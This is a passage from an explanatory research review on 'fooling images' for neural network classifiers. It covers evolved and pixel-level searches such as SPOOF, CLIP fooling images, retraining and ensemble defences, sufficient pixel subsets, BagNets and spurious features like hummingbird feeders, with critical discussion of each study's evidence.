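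Layer normalisation prevents the unbounded growth that the ReLU theorem describes, but that growth mostly concerns inputs that aren't images. A classifier can still label static confidently, because a bounded lead can be large. With 1,000 classes, a lead of 16.1 over every other class's logit is enough for 99.99% confidence.

### The drift towards a cautious answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that unfamiliar images on average get lower confidence scores than familiar ones, so networks do not simply become more confident with distance from familiar images. They compared predictions with the "optimal constant solution", their term for the best answer a network could give if it had to answer every input identically. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, this is the share of each class in the training set, about 0.1%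 per class on ImageNet.

Kang and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as blur, noise, and sketches in place of photographs. They scored how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple model to tell it apart from the training data and taking that model's average certainty. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant solution. This held for convolutional networks and a text transformer, and for three loss functions.

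Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a signal that fades inside the network. Training aligns each layer's weights with the few directions in which the activations of training images mostly lie. The activations of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside these directions, so each layer's weights pass on less of them, and the loss builds up from layer to layer. The final output then comes mostly from the biases, constants that each layer adds whatever the input. When Kang and colleagues replaced the activations near the end of a network with zeros, the output was close to the constant solution. They saw similar trends in the activations with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation.

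This is compatible with the ReLU theorem because the two results concern different kinds of distance. Hein and colleagues make an input larger and larger, while Kang and colleagues, in their theoretical analysis, limit the size of inputs and let their direction become unfamiliar. Even if a ReLU network passes on only a thousandth of an unfamiliar signal, making the input a million times larger can still give one class a huge lead. Valid images are limited in size, so the fading signal is usually the better guide to confidence on them. The noise measurements of Hein and colleagues partly fit this, since confidence was lower on noise than on test images but still far above the cautious 10% or 1%.

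A search for high confidence can undo the fading. In Kang and colleagues' analysis, an unfamiliar input can still produce a large output if its activations line up with a narrow set of directions in every layer. Random static almost never does this, but a search for high confidence favours changes that bring the activations closer to those directions. Kang and colleagues observed the effect when they changed MNIST digits with a single gradient step intended to cause errors. The altered digits were less familiar than the originals, yet their activations were larger in every layer measured, and the predictions moved away from the constant solution. The researchers think the gradient step had aligned the activations with the weights. The same explanation should apply to fooling images, which are made with many such steps, although the researchers did not test any.

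Another exception in their experiments involved no search. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant answer when Kang and colleagues blurred the photographs. When they instead added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the activations grew and the estimated ages rose. They are not sure why, but they guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise contained a cue that the network uses on ordinary faces.

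## Do newer networks, or networks trained on such images, resist?

Later networks make far fewer errors on photographs than AlexNet, which dates from 2012. To find out whether they are also harder to fool, Gupta and colleagues repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They also introduced a simpler search called SPOOF. The transformer, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool.

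### One pixel value at a time

SPOOF starts from a black image and a target class. At each step it picks a random pixel, replaces one of its three colour values with a random one, and runs the image through the network. It keeps the change only if the confidence in the target class rises. Each class gets 50,000 steps and the image has 150,528 colour values, so at least two thirds of the values stay at zero.

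Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki published a related idea in 2023, "sparse fooling images", in which an evolutionary method alters a few pixels of a blank canvas. According to Gupta and colleagues, the method worked on small datasets but failed on ImageNet.

The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The small budgets match the original experiments, with about 2,000 images per class for CPPNs and 8,000 for the direct encoding. The large budget is 50,000 images per class, the same as for SPOOF.

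| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, small budget | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, large budget | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding, small budget | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, large budget | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |
| Pixels that SPOOF changed | 2.35% | 1.25% | 3.62% |

The small-budget figures for AlexNet are close to the original 88.11% and 21.59%, so the replication succeeded. AlexNet's apparent resistance to static disappeared with the larger budget.

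ResNet-50 was generally the hardest network to fool with the two older searches, but SPOOF reached a median confidence of 98.02% on it by changing about 630 of the image's 50,176 pixels. With only the small budget, the direct encoding reached 95% confidence on the transformer but stayed below 30% on both convolutional networks. The transformer resisted better than AlexNet only against CPPN patterns.

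The difference between the networks is clearer in the means than in the medians. SPOOF's mean confidence was 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50, so it failed to produce high confidence for a sizeable minority of classes. Its mean on the transformer was 99.41%, so it can have failed for very few classes.

The transformer gives confident labels to static even though layer normalisation keeps its logits bounded, which confirms that such labels do not require unbounded logits. The result doesn't show that the transformer design is to blame, because Gupta and colleagues tested only one transformer, and it differs from the two convolutional networks in its training recipe as well as its design.

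SPOOF worked best when it started from a black image, was slightly slower from white, and did worst from random static. This may be partly because its steps are smaller when it starts from static. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random new value differs from black or white by a half on average, but from another random value by only a third. The search also has to work against the thousands of random contributions already in the static.

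SPOOF also takes little compute. On AlexNet, it took 12 minutes of GPU time for all 1,000 classes, compared with almost 74 hours for the large CPPN search.

### A class for fooling images

An ordinary classifier has no correct label for a fooling image and isn't trained on any. To test whether this was why such images fool it, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images that fooled a network, put them in a new class, trained a second network on the enlarged dataset, and repeated the evolutionary search on it.

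Training networks to recognise fooling images as an extra class did not make them resistant on MNIST. The new class began with 6,000 images, about as many as each digit has, and Nguyen and colleagues added 1,000 more in every round, evolved to fool the latest network. After 15 rounds the class made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence for newly evolved images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth. Each network learned to recognise the fooling images it had trained on, with an overall error rate of around 1% or less, but the next search found new images that fooled it.

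Retraining on fooling images worked much better on ImageNet. After one round with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are themselves simple strokes on a plain background.

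Nguyen and colleagues gave the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like them. This suggests it had learned the general style of CPPN images. That makes a further CPPN search harder, but the network also rejects drawings that a person would recognise. Nguyen and colleagues did not report whether it resisted static.

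Gupta and colleagues tried the same cure a decade later, adding 10,000 fooling images to the training set as a 1,001st class. They got a mostly negative result:

| Search | AlexNet, before → after | ResNet-50, before → after | ViT-B/16, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, small budget | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct encoding, large budget | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
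| SPOOF | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Retraining stopped only the direct encoding on ResNet-50. SPOOF's medians rose, but SPOOF got 150,000 steps per class on the retrained networks instead of 50,000, so the rise doesn't show that retraining made the networks easier to fool. Gupta and colleagues report that retraining delayed SPOOF.

The clearest comparison between the two studies is AlexNet under the CPPN search with the small budget. Retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7% in Nguyen and colleagues' study, but only from 90.81% to 83.97% in Gupta and colleagues' study. The main difference is that Nguyen and colleagues trained all the layers on the enlarged dataset, which took about ten days on one GPU, while Gupta and colleagues froze every layer except the last and trained that one for ten epochs (passes through the training data).

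The last layer only computes weighted sums of the features from the earlier layers. If no existing feature separates CPPN patterns from photographs, a new weighted sum may not do so either, or the search may easily find a pattern on the wrong side of the new boundary. When all the layers can change, the network can develop features for the CPPN style, as the PicBreeder test suggests it did. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so their conclusion that retraining offers "no meaningful resilience" is too strong. Their result does show that the existing features of three well-known networks offer little protection. Settling the question would require retraining all the layers on several kinds of fooling images, then attacking the network with a kind it had not seen.

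### Three networks at once

If a fooling image exploits peculiarities of a single network, several networks together should be harder to fool. Nguyen and colleagues used the CPPN search to look for images with high average confidence across AlexNet, GoogLeNet (a deeper convolutional network) and CaffeNet. To average 90%, an image must get at least 70% from each network, because the other two can give at most 100% each.

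After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2%, and 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average confidence of at least 90%. The median for AlexNet alone was 88.1%, although that search ran for 5,000 generations. So the ensemble made fooling harder but didn't prevent it. The ensemble was fairly weak, since CaffeNet is a slight variation on AlexNet and all three networks trained on the same photographs. Peculiarities of single networks may account for some of the confidence, but not most of it.

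### Training a network to be unsure

Hein and colleagues, who proved the theorem about ReLU networks, also proposed a remedy for images of ordinary brightness. They added noise images to the training and penalised high confidence on them. In a stronger version, they first searched near each noise image for the variant that the network classified with the highest confidence, then trained the network to be less confident on that variant. They reported that this greatly reduced confidence far from the training data, with little effect on test error or on confidence in real test images. They used datasets of small images, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the result may not carry over to ImageNet.

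This suggests that high confidence on noise comes partly from an omission in training, which a penalty can correct, at least for the kinds of noise it covers. The penalty cannot remove the effect described by the theorem, because the theorem holds for practically any ReLU network, however it was trained. Rashid and colleagues illustrate this on a toy problem with a related method, outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes on unfamiliar examples. The network's confidence falls at first with distance from the data, but becomes high again much further out.

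An extra "none" class has the same weakness. Far from the training data, one logit eventually outgrows the others, and it may not be the one for "none". An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant. To fix this weakness, Rashid and colleagues made the "none" logit a weighted sum of the squares of those outputs, with only positive weights. When the outputs grow tenfold, the ordinary logits grow roughly tenfold and the "none" logit roughly a hundredfold. Rashid and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with this change chooses "none" for almost every input once the input is scaled up enough.

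The guarantee, like the theorem, concerns inputs with pixel values far larger than any valid image can have. On valid images, the extra class has to learn from examples like any other, and Rashid and colleagues train it on a separate set of unfamiliar images. The squared terms could still help against some fooling images. Kang and colleagues found that digits altered to cause errors produced larger activations than the originals. If static found by search also produces larger activations, the extra logit would rise too.

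### A model of which images are likely

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that a generative model's p(x), the probability of the image itself, would expose fooling images. Once generative models of photographs were good enough to test, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) reported a serious problem. Several types of model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. The highest likelihoods went to images of a single colour.

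Even an accurate model can give a plain image a higher p(x) than any particular photograph, though it was trained on photographs. The same thing can happen with coin tosses. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Nobody will ever see that sequence, because vastly more sequences have around 600 heads, and together they take up nearly all the probability. A filter that rejects only improbable sequences would still accept 1,000 heads.

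Whether this safeguard works therefore probably depends on the kind of fooling image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a filter should catch directly encoded static, whose independent pixel values should give it a very low p(x). SPOOF's images are almost entirely black, and many CPPN images consist of smooth, regular areas, so they could pass. Also rejecting images with an unusually high p(x) would catch some of these, but a search could then aim for an ordinary p(x) along with high confidence.

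### Models that match images with text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) scores how well an image matches a text, instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. One network turns the image into a vector and another turns the text into a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when the image and text are unrelated. Even well-matched pairs usually score only about 0.3.

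CLIP scores an image against captions the user supplies, so one of them can describe static. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to score a random noise image against the titles of ten famous paintings and the caption "Random noise image". The noise image scored between 0.12 and 0.18 on the titles and 0.28 on the correct caption, about as high as "The Scream" scored on its own title.

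Freiberger and colleagues then searched for a single image that would match all ten titles. At every step, gradient ascent raised the lowest of the ten scores, which kept the image from matching only a few titles well. The real paintings scored 0.27 to 0.33 on their own titles, while the optimised image scored 0.54 or 0.55 on every title. It scored only 0.24 on the caption "Random noise image".

They also ran a search that does not need CLIP's weights. It varied the 7,056 numbers from which the decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, builds a picture, instead of mutating pixels directly. After 18,000 rounds with about 31 candidates each, the best image scored between 0.32 and 0.38, at least as high as the real paintings.

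These scores are not confidences. If someone used CLIP to choose among the ten titles for the optimised image, no title would stand out much, since all ten scores are nearly equal. The harm comes in image search, where the system ranks images against a single caption. A search for the "Mona Lisa" would rank the optimised image above the painting itself, and the same would happen with "Guernica". Freiberger and colleagues found that images optimised for a few captions also scored highly on many related ones.

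Their explanation is the modality gap. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in somewhat separate regions, which limits how close a real photograph's vector can get to its caption's. An image unlike any photograph need not be subject to this limit, and can come closer to many captions at once than the right photographs do. They report that narrowing the gap made the optimised images less effective, which supports this explanation. If they are right, CLIP has the same weakness as ordinary classifiers, because training constrains the scores only for realistic images.

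### Offering the answer "unknown"

A vision-language model answers questions about images in words, so it can decline to answer. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models on 300 questions about whether a certain object appears in a photograph. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". The researchers degraded the photographs and counted how often each model chose "unknown". In a separate test, the models described pictures freely, and the researchers used the AMBER benchmark to check the descriptions for objects that were not on its list for the original photograph.

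| Model | "Unknown", black picture | "Unknown", photograph with 75% noise | Descriptions of a black picture with a wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 78% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 81% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 3% | 78.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Molmo-7B | 0% | 16% | 0% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that most of the models rarely choose "unknown" even with very weak evidence. But the black picture is a poor test of this, because "no" is a true answer when a model is asked whether the picture shows a baseball glove. Six of the seven models answered "no" to nearly every question about it, except that InternVL3 answered "unknown" to 11%. Gemma, the seventh, answered "yes" to 36%.

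In the "75% noise" condition, each pixel is a mixture of 75% random noise and 25% of the original photograph, so the picture is not pure static. Some usable information evidently remains, because the five models that seldom or never chose "unknown" answered between 62% and 74% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. It was therefore not unreasonable for them to give definite answers. Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" far more often, and Gemma gave a definite answer to only 22% of the questions, which was "yes" every time. Lan and colleagues also define a setting with 100% noise but report no results for it, so the experiment doesn't show how these models respond to pure static.

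The models differ widely even within one family. Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of the noisy photographs, while Qwen3-VL-8B never did. When describing a black picture, the larger model named a wrong object 5.1% of the time and the smaller one 95.5%. Lan and colleagues caution that the extreme figures for free descriptions may partly reflect how the benchmark scores unusual replies. For example, InternVL3 and Molmo score 0% for wrong objects, but also 0% for the objects they should have named in the original photograph, so they probably named no objects.

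## Can a few cues be enough to trigger a class?

The patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved look abstract, but many contain features of the class the network assigned them. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of the animal, the "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. Among the digit patterns, those that LeNet labelled "1" tend to have vertical bars, and those it labelled "2" tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

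Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search selects images that score highly for a class. To score highly, an image needs discriminative features, which separate the class from others, but not every feature typical of the class. Five arms are typical of a starfish, but orange on blue may be enough if few other ImageNet classes share that combination.

This suggests that any of several small sets of cues can trigger a class, without the object.

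### One class, several patterns

In a single run of the search, closely related classes often had similar images. One kind of pattern got high confidence for three types of lizard, and another for three types of small, fluffy dog. This is unsurprising, because the best images for different classes descend from one another. A separate run produced different patterns for the same lizards and dogs, so more than one pattern can trigger a class.

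Many of the patterns repeat one motif. Repetition might raise the network's confidence, or it might appear only because CPPNs produce it easily. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. Confidence fell in many images, but only slightly. They argue that a network that had learned the global structure of objects should give low scores to such images, since photographs rarely show many pairs of fox ears. The argument is weaker for objects that come in groups, such as strawberries.

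"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" also reports that images evolved to fool one network can fool another. When two ImageNet networks had the same design and training photographs but different random starting weights, an average of 64.4% of the images evolved on one got the same label from the other. Between two networks of different designs, AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of GoogLeNet's images, and GoogLeNet to 17.3% of AlexNet's. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would match 0.1% of the time.

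High confidence carried over to a second network less often than the label did. Only 6.1% of the images got the same label with over 99% confidence from both networks of the same design. Probably fewer than half reached 99% even on the network used in the search, since the median in the main experiment was 88%. When the two networks agreed on the label, the one used in the search gave the higher confidence 96.6% of the time. So the patterns seem to contain cues that many networks learn from the same photographs, along with details that suit only one network.

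### Fifty-one pixels from a photograph

A search can also start from a real photograph and remove as much as possible without losing the label. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did this using "sufficient input subsets". A sufficient input subset is a minimal set S of pixels for which f(x_S) ≥ τ. Here f is the network's confidence in the label it gave the whole photograph x, x_S is the photograph with every pixel outside S masked, and τ is a chosen threshold, such as 99%. Masking replaces a pixel with the average value over all images. The procedure has four steps:

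1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, and record the confidence each time.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss does the least harm.
3. Repeat until no pixels remain.
4. Starting from a fully masked image, restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ.

This takes about half a million runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has only 1,024 pixels, and would take about 4 billion for an ImageNet photograph of 299 × 299 pixels. Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient to rank the ImageNet pixels and masked 100 at a time.

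On CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks needed an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of an image's pixels, or about 25, to keep 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues then kept the top 5% of pixels (51) in every image and measured accuracy.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Whole | 5% of pixels, chosen by the procedure | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
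| Whole | 5% of pixels, random | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 5%, chosen | 5%, chosen | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| 5%, random | 5%, random | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The networks were as accurate with 95% of the pixels masked as they were on whole photographs, and slightly more confident on average. Four people who classified such images got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing. They got 40.0% right when they saw 30% of the pixels and 68.2% when they saw half.

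Carter and colleagues call this "overinterpretation", where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. By this report's definition, the masked photographs are also fooling images. They resemble SPOOF's images, but their few coloured pixels come from a photograph of the right class, while SPOOF generates its own.

That difference may matter less than it seems. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so the procedure may find a combination that suits one network even if the pixels carry little information about the object. The transfer results suggest this. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained in the same way reached only 25.8% on the same subsets, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. The evolved patterns on ImageNet kept their label far more often between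 two networks of the same design, even though chance agreement there is a hundred times lower. A useful control would be to pick 51 pixels from a photograph of a cat to maximise confidence in "ship". If that usually worked, a sufficient subset would show little about how the network recognises cats.

Carter and colleagues found that ensembles of five to fifteen networks need larger subsets of pixels to give a confident label than single networks do, as one would expect if each network responds to different pixels. The ensembles were also more accurate than their individual networks.

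### What the retrained networks learned

To show that the subsets are not just quirks of single networks, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the chosen 5% of pixels in each training image. The new networks classified the chosen 5% of test images almost as well as ordinary networks classify whole photographs. This held even when the new network had a different design from the one used to choose the pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets are valid statistical patterns in CIFAR-10, which a network can learn from the training images and apply to new ones.

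The paper's own figures suggest a different explanation. An ordinary ResNet20 gets 92.5% accuracy on whole photographs, but one trained and tested on only the twentieth of each image's pixels chosen by a ResNet18 got 94.9%. A ResNet18 trained on a ResNet20's choices got 92.5%, although it gets 95.2% on whole photographs. In both cases the accuracy is about what the network that chose the pixels gets on whole photographs.

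This is probably because the choice of pixels reveals the label. The choosing network uses the whole test photograph to assign a label, and the procedure then keeps the pixels that best support that label. A second network can learn to infer the label from which pixels were kept, even when the label is wrong.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues demonstrated a similar leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Attribution methods score how much each pixel contributed to a label. The team trained a network on black-and-white masks that recorded only which pixels a method had picked out. Without any pixel values, the network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 85% with full images. They give the example of a task where the network must say whether an object is on the left or the right, so a mask around the object reveals the answer. They did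 not test Carter and colleagues' subsets, but those subsets also come from a procedure that depends on the label.

Another objection to retraining, repeated in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), is that the retrained network is only a surrogate, so findings about it may not hold for the original. Carter and colleagues' results support this. Their networks trained on chosen pixels had an accuracy of only about 21% (ResNet20 and ResNet18) and 42% (VGG16) on whole photographs. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that such networks may not use the same features as networks trained on whole images.

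Randomly chosen pixels are better evidence than pixels chosen by a network, because a random choice can't reveal the label. Networks trained on images reduced to 51 random pixels reached about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, five times the rate of guessing.

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on a random 10% of the pixels achieved most of the accuracy of one trained on a chosen 10%. The random pixels gave 64.5% accuracy and the chosen pixels 71.4%, against 77.2% for a network trained and tested on whole photographs. By top-5 accuracy, which checks whether the correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels, random pixels did slightly better than chosen ones (85.4% against 83.7%). Ten per cent of a 299 × 299 image is about 8,900 pixels, roughly as many as in a 94 × 94 thumbnail, so it isn't very surprising that much of the class information survives.

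### Pixels at the border

Carter and colleagues also mapped the sufficient pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These pixels were concentrated along the image borders, although the objects are often near the centre. They traced the plate and table in a photograph of a pizza, included bamboo in one of a giant panda, and were in the sky in one of a traffic light. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, and conclude that border pixels are sufficient for training and testing on ImageNet. However, the training run behind that claim used whichever 10% of pixels the procedure had kept, not a fixed strip along the edge.

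The location of the pixels also depends on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient shortcut, the method used on ImageNet, favoured the borders, but the slow procedure that masks one pixel at a time generally did not. The slow procedure did put many of ResNet20's pixels along the bottom edge, but only because of how it broke ties, and the pixels moved towards the centre when Carter and colleagues broke ties at random. They reply that every subset is sufficient wherever it lies, because each one was checked on the network. That is true, but it shows only that border pixels can produce the label.

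In a later study, *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) found the pixels elsewhere. They used a search called ReX, which masks large blocks of the image and then refines the blocks that matter. They cite earlier tests in which ReX's pixel sets almost always lay inside, or overlapped, the outline a person had drawn around the object.

ReX's sets were also larger. It needed 24% of the image on average to keep Inception v3's label at any confidence, while Carter and colleagues kept at least 90% confidence with 9%. The comparison is rough because Carter and colleagues counted only photographs that the network had labelled confidently. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest set, so there may be smaller sets than the ones reported as "minimal".

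Across 15 networks, the average set ranged from about 5% of the image, for the largest ConvNeXt and EVA networks, to 25% for an Inception network. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) likewise reports that ResNet-50 and a small transformer needed far fewer pixels than MobileNet. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small sets of the largest networks may indicate overfitting. These networks may instead cope better with masked images, which are unlike any photograph in their training data. Kelly and colleagues also treat set size as a good indicator of this kind of robustness.

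Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, and took this as a sign that spurious cues cause errors. But in all 15 of Kelly and colleagues' networks, misclassified images needed larger sets. The studies' different criteria may explain part of this disagreement. A wrong label often leads its rivals only narrowly, so masking a few pixels can be enough to change it. Kelly and colleagues included such images, whereas Carter and colleagues looked only at images whose confidence already exceeded the threshold. In those confident mistakes, one small, strong cue may have outweighed everything else.

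Subset size also varies between classes, which fits the difficulty of evolving images that are classified as dogs. The five ImageNet classes that needed the most pixels in Carter and colleagues' analysis include three dog breeds: English foxhound (40.0% of the image), Japanese spaniel (27.3%) and whippet (27.0%). A bearskin hat needed 1.1% and a bath towel 1.3%. Softmax may again be the reason, since ImageNet has many more classes similar to a dog breed than to a bearskin.

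### Adding up evidence from patches

If small cues can trigger a class, a network that uses only small cues should do reasonably well on ordinary photographs. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such networks, called BagNets, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace most of the 3 × 3 filters, so that each final feature depends on only a small square patch of the image. The network gives every patch a score for each class, averages the scores over the patches, and applies softmax to the averages. It does not use where a patch lies or what is next to it.

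| Network | Share of a 224 × 224 image in one patch | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17 × 17 patches | 0.6% | 80.5% (about the same as AlexNet) |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 patches | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% |

The highest-scoring patches show which cues the BagNets used. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often contained fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up the fish in the training photographs. The BagNets identified book jackets by their text, so they misclassified some T-shirts and websites with writing on them. The cue for "groom" was the place where a suit meets a neck, which also appears in photographs of many other men in suits.

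Averaging also explains why a repeated motif can score higher than a photograph. Suppose an image has 100 patches, and each patch scores 20 for "remote control" if it shows buttons and 0 otherwise. A photograph with buttons in 5 patches scores 5 × 20 / 100 = 1, while an image tiled with buttons scores 100 × 20 / 100 = 20. In Brendel and Bethge's example, five unconnected wheels would give more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle, because the network does not require a frame or a saddle.

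In this example, removing half of the tiles would halve the logit, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that removing repeats lowered the confidence only slightly. Both can be true, because confidence hardly changes once the lead is large. With 1,000 classes and all the other logits at 0, an image with a lead of 40 can lose half its copies and still have over 99.999% confidence, but an image with a lead of 16.1 would fall from 99.99% to about 76%. The small drops could therefore mean that the evolved images had much larger leads than they needed. They could also mean that the network needs only a few copies and gains little from the rest, in which case the copies' contributions would not simply add up. We could tell which by comparing the logits before and after each removal, but not from the reported confidences.

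Ordinary networks resemble BagNets to different degrees. Brendel and Bethge masked several separate patches of an image, one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the drops in the logit from masking each patch alone add up to the drop from masking them all. The same was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more from this sum, so in those networks the effect of one part of the image depends more on the other parts.

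They also used a BagNet to choose the 100 most important tiles of 8 × 8 pixels in each image, about 13% of its area, and masked them. When the BagNet used 17-pixel patches, the masking lowered the average probability of the leading class to 15% for VGG-16 and 26% for ResNet-50. Four standard attribution methods were worse at finding the important tiles, even though they had access to the tested network's weights. The best of them lowered the probability to 16% and 38%. So removing the small patches that matter to a BagNet also makes ordinary networks less confident.

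### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Masked photographs and evolved patterns are unlike anything in the training data, so a network's response to them may not carry over to real scenes. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Spurious Features Everywhere* by using unaltered photographs. They looked for what they call harmful spurious features, which are objects that trigger a class when the class itself is absent.

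They began with an adversarially robust ResNet-50, a network trained to resist adversarial examples. For each class, they split the logit into a sum of contributions, each from one direction in which the class's training images vary. They then changed a plain grey image to increase a single contribution. For one direction in the "hummingbird" class, this produced a bird feeder and no bird. A feeder was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one in another 15%. One person went through the ten most promising directions for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the findings, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

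To confirm that a feature that often appears with a class was enough on its own to trigger it, researchers searched 9 million photographs for ones containing the feature but not the class. Four networks, three of them ordinary, gave the same labels to many of these photographs, such as "hummingbird" for feeders and red flowers, "freight car" for graffiti, and "koala" for eucalyptus leaves. Some of the feeder photographs showed bees, and the networks still labelled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

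Neuhaus and colleagues then collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features and measured how well a network separates them from genuine test photographs of the class. They scored this by AUROC, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. They also tried a repair called SpuFix, which removes the positive contributions of the known spurious features from the logits without retraining.

| Network | Larger training set first? | Score, before → after repair | ImageNet accuracy, before → after repair |
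|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | No | 0.630 → 0.763 | 57.4% → 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | No | 0.803 → 0.819 | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| ViT-B | No | 0.850 → 0.859 | 81.1% → 81.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Yes | 0.910 → 0.913 | 87.0% → 87.0% |
| ViT-B | Yes | 0.917 → 0.925 | 86.0% → 85.9% |

Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images did no better. The scores overstate how often a random photograph of a feeder would get the wrong label, because the test set includes only photographs that at least two of four networks had already mislabelled.

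### Sufficient cues and the cues a network uses

These results show that certain cues are enough to produce a label under certain conditions, but not that a network uses those cues when it labels an ordinary photograph. A person can name a pineapple from a patch of rind but still use the leaves when they are visible.

More than one cue is usually sufficient. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for the smallest sets of image regions that keep at least 90% of a network's original score when everything else is blurred, and notes that one photograph often has several such sets. Kelly and colleagues likewise do not claim that the set they report is the only information relevant to the network. If the beak, the wing and the feeder would each be enough for "hummingbird", finding that the feeder is enough does not show how much it adds when the beak is also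 there.

A strange cue can still be good evidence. In ImageNet's training photographs, hummingbird feeders appear only in the hummingbird class, so training rewards a classifier for treating a feeder as evidence of the bird, and the classifier will usually be right on similar test photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the same features misled networks of very different designs, and they attribute the problem mainly to the training set. Carter and colleagues make the same point about CIFAR-10, although the leak through the choice of pixels weakens their evidence.

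Testing whether a network needs a cue means removing the cue and leaving the rest. SpuFix comes close to such a test, and it reduced accuracy very little. The networks in the table lost between 0 and 0.1 percentage points, except for the robust ResNet-50, which lost 0.6. Neuhaus and colleagues report that several of the robust network's new errors were on classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where the cropped test photograph often doesn't show the object. The network had been getting those right from the surroundings. The repair was only partial, since the scores in the table rose by 0.016 or less for the ordinary networks, so the test may have missed some reliance on these cues. But on most photographs, the networks evidently had enough other evidence for the label.

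## Do networks use real patterns that people cannot see?

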